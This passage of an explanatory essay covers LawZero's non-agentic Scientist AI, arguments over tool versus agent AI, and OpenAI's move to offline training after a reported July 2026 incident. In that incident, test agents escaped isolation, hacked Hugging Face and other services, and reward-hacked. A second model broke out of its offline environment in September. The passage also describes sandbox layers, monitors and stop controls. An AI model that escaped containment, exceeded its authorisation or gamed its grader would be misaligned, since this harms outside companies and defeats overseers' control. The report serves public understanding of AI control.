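Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the independence assumption. A network that misunderstood one form of manipulation might misjudge it every time. If a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration. But they say neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice, and they have not proved that $R$ is small for any specific danger. Researchers could refute the claim by finding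 many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove it.

### What LawZero has produced

LawZero has raised a lot of money but has few results so far. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that a Gates Foundation grant brought the total to more than $35 million. By February 2026, LawZero was raising money to expand to over 200 staff, according to Canada's AI minister in Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026).

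In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

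The published work is mostly theory. Besides the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview, LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might recognise that it is in training. The page lists no results from a working Scientist AI or a guardrail based on one.

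The safety case also sets requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no complete method. In 2025, Bengio's team noted that researchers had tried the techniques for weighting theories only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models. A guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would need to match the leading laboratories with much less money. In the short term, the team plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails, but those models may have picked up human goals from their training.

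LawZero has not yet built Scientist AI, so nobody can measure its alignment tax. Bengio and colleagues predict that more computing power would make the system both more accurate and safer, because its answers would get closer to the one correct answer to each question.

### Two related ways to limit agency

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing the work among a large collection of systems instead, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Each system would do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some would help develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

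Drexler's proposal is less restrictive than Scientist AI because its services can act and learn by reinforcement. Its safety comes from limits on each task and from people's control over how the services fit together. Those limits could erode if companies kept combining services to save time, until the combination behaved like a single agent.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. By this standard, a program that predicts how proteins fold can be extremely capable because it is narrow and does not act by itself, and a self-driving car can act by itself because it only drives.

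Aguirre would enforce this with limits on computing power and legal liability that is strictest for systems combining all three properties. His proposal allows many more products than a ban on agents would, but regulators would have to decide how much of each property is too much. A software update that gives a general chatbot new permissions can make it more autonomous without new training.

### Why agents may outperform tools

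The idea of keeping advanced AI as a tool is older than any of these proposals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that such an AI could work like a map program, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform tools both at getting things done and at learning.

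Part of the argument is about speed. If a system makes 1,000 small decisions a day, a person who spends one minute checking each needs nearly 17 hours. The person will be tempted to approve decisions without reading them, and if they do, the tool works as an agent in practice. Some work, such as automated stock trading, moves too fast for people to approve each action. A company that removes the person gains an advantage, and its rivals come under pressure to do the same.

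Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Learning involves choices about which examples to study, which experiment to run, how long to think and when to look something up. A system trained to act can learn to make these choices well and can even help design better neural networks, while a passive predictor has to work with whatever data and methods it receives.

A learner that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner must find a material's melting point, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it chooses the temperature for each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If the temperatures are random, it needs about 2,000 tests before the remaining range averages one degree.

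A system that acts also learns what causes what. If it could assign treatments itself, it would have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia models, but it would have harmed some patients in the process.

Later developments fit Branwen's argument fairly well. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* attributes record results in programming and science to training models on the outcomes of whole series of actions. On one test of real software problems, the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December, though other improvements probably contributed.

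Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing good experiments does not require an agent. A separate part of Scientist AI would propose experiments according to how much they should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - E[H(T \mid \text{result of } e)]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, as before, and $e$ is an experiment. In the melting-point case, a first test at 500 degrees yields one bit of information and a test at 100 degrees yields only 0.47, so the system would recommend 500 degrees. It would need ten tests, as many as an agent would. People would carry out the tests, and another copy of the system would screen the proposals for danger.

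This answer works well for experiments that people can specify clearly, but it is less complete for the many small choices that Branwen describes, such as which tools to use or when to stop thinking. Choosing experiments for the information they provide also brings back a little of the agency that the design removes, since a system could raise its apparent information gain by tampering with the source of the results. Bengio's team would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system can consider.

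The reply also does little to address the loss of speed. Waiting for a person matters much more in work that consists of thousands of quick decisions than in research where each experiment takes months.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Another objection is that anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent. A short program could prompt the predictor for what a skilled person would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next prompt and repeat. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the power to act, and the predictor supplies the intelligence. This can be dangerous even if the predictor has no hidden aims, because an accurate prediction of what a skilled criminal would do next gives the program a harmful step to carry out.

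Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves. As a technical safeguard, they propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and refuse those that are too risky. They also call for security around the system and laws on its use, because someone who obtained an unguarded copy could leave out the checks. The 2026 safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

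An agent built this way would still have some advantages over today's agents. Its goal would be written in a program that people could read, and the predictor would have no goals of its own that could lead it to hide a plan's risks. These advantages reduce the risk of accidental loss of control but do little to stop a person who wants to cause harm. Scientist AI is closer to Kletz's fire insulation, which can be removed, than to a material that is safe because it does not burn.

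Commercial pressure makes the conversion likely. Bengio told TIME that people do not need agents to get the benefits of AI. But in January 2026 he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, attracted by quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Google and OpenAI also use agents for their own work.

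The spread of agents supports the economic half of Branwen's argument, because it shows that customers and companies value them. It does not show that science needs agents, since nobody has built a Scientist AI to compare them with. A drug discovery laboratory might lose little by using a predictor instead of an agent, because people have to run the trials anyway, while a company that sells automated office work would lose most of its product.

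Such a company is more likely to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, which lets it keep its agents. The company then gives up no agency, and safety depends on how well the guardrail estimates harm.

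## Training without live internet access after the Hugging Face incident

A company that sells agents can still limit what they can reach while learning. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Three months earlier, agents in one of its tests had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

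### Why developers train agents online

Many of OpenAI's recent models power agents such as Dots, which browse websites and use apps for customers. These agents need websites to practise on, and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers an internet connection useful for teaching browsing and other web skills. Real websites are awkward in ways that are hard to invent. A form may reject a date in the wrong format, or a shop may sell out of an item during the day. An agent may also need today's exchange rate or software published last week.

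However, practising on real websites can affect other people. An agent learning to book hotels might make thousands of attempts, and each mistake could block a room that somebody else wanted. The web also contains the answers to many training tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the reward hacks the company sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

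### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, could exploit software flaws. The agents got online and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took a limited amount of private data, obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and copied some private test data into a public dataset. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

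Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, which investigated separately with Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

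Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about who is liable for such an attack and how quickly a company must disclose it.

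The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents already had an answer but wrongly believed the grader would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Companies that had no part in the test bore much of the harm from this reward hacking.

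### Replacing the internet with a copy

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" where models in training learn to browse, search and use applications on a stored copy of the web. In a November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI repeated that frontier training has "no live internet access".

OpenAI had already built this offline environment when, in a second incident on 20 September, a research model in training escaped from it and gained limited access to the internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it then paused frontier training to strengthen containment.

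The November post describes three layers of isolation. Suppose an agent writes a program that tries to contact an outside website. The program runs in a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and commands it can use. If it gets past those limits, it is still inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the physical machine and from other agents' work. If it escapes that too, network and cloud perimeters block its path to the internet and to the rest of OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to get an agent online.

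Several layers are especially useful in training because agents make so many attempts. If one attempt in a million gets through all the layers, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one escape. If the escape helps the agent complete its task, the reward makes further escapes more likely.

In Kletz's terms, OpenAI has removed a hazard but relies on guards to keep it out. Its training machines still have some outside connections, so their isolation depends on software that blocks unauthorized traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that full isolation is not yet possible because tests need some outside connections to run and for people to monitor them.

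The stored copy can replace some of the lost practice. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI will also use simulated internet environments. Neither gives the agent current news. An agent can read a hotel's real prices on a stored page but can't complete a booking there. A simulated hotel site can take the booking or reject the payment card, but only if its programmers included those steps.

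For some kinds of training, the substitutes may be better than the live web. Developers can start every attempt from the same page, so they can compare attempts fairly. They can also leave out pages that contain the answers, which removes one opportunity for reward hacking. To that extent, an agent could become both more honest and more skilled.

### What the restrictions cost

The most visible cost was time. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and October:

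| What stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

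Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause, but OpenAI stopped many research jobs that ran code or used online tools. It restarted them one by one as they met its new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the new machines first. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models, this time offline and behind stronger barriers.

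OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a system card by November, so the decision may have set OpenAI back by only weeks.

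Giving up live internet access caused only some of these setbacks. The pauses gave engineers time to rebuild the training environment, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A developer that had trained offline from the start might have avoided much of the delay. The lasting drawback of offline training would be agents that are worse at using the real web.

OpenAI has described its losses mostly in general terms. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claims that the September pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

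The clearest figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI expanded at the same time. It estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check. At that rate, a company that monitored everything with a fixed amount of computing power would have about 17% less for the work itself. But monitoring is a safeguard that OpenAI would probably need with or without an internet connection, so the figure doesn't measure what is lost by training without one.

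Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much capability a model loses by training offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's view that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". That may be right, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on the live web and one on a stored version of it, and compare how well they complete tasks on real websites. Doing this with a model that can break into other companies' servers would be reckless. A weaker model would be safer, but the result might not hold for stronger ones, which could learn more from live practice or adapt more easily without it.

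### Too costly or too weak?

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised Astra's reported design, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet completely would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026). He questioned whether the gain in safety would justify that burden for a company acting alone.

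OpenAI chose a much milder measure than the one Adler described, since its researchers can still work from their offices. Even so, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Each change could accidentally open a gap. The engineer still thought the problem could be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

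There is better evidence that the measures could be too weak. After the July incident, OpenAI cut the number of outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then had its own agents attack the new setup, and they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. It expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

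The company has therefore added ways to stop an agent that escapes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, describes a control that halts further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order. Someone must notice the problem before giving that order. In July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by the 11th, and OpenAI's security alert came on the 19th. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects worrying activity.

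The restriction also applies only while a model is in training or evaluation. Once OpenAI starts using a model internally, staff can give it broader access to the internet and to the company's code and Slack messages. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. One reason to be stricter earlier is that a model in training may not have completed its safety training. But a model can learn to cheat offline too. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system became more common, and training reinforced them. Cutting off internet access keeps such attempts away from other companies' computers, but a model can still learn the habit and repeat it once it is online.

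### Who decides, and who can check

OpenAI removed live access only after its agents had harmed other companies, although it had earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen an agent go online without permission in late May. If OpenAI had applied the *Edwards* standard then, it would have had to show that keeping its agents offline was grossly disproportionate to the risk. That would have been hard, because the main argument for a connection was convenience and better practice.

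The US government has put some pressure on AI companies through a White House directive telling them to secure their systems, which IANS mentions was issued after Anthropic's Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations. But OpenAI set its own rule on internet access and can withdraw it. It plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would be.

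Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors get a secure workspace on site, and the arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. This is an improvement on relying on the company's blog posts. Still, a visiting team would find it hard to confirm that every training job stays offline when thousands of people keep changing the environments. The public can only see what OpenAI and the assessors publish.

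The objection that a rival will go ahead anyway is weaker here than for many other techniques, because each company's escaped agents add to the damage. OpenAI is not entirely alone, since Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. Competition still affects how long the restriction will last. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. If its agents fall behind those of a competitor that trains on the live web, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.
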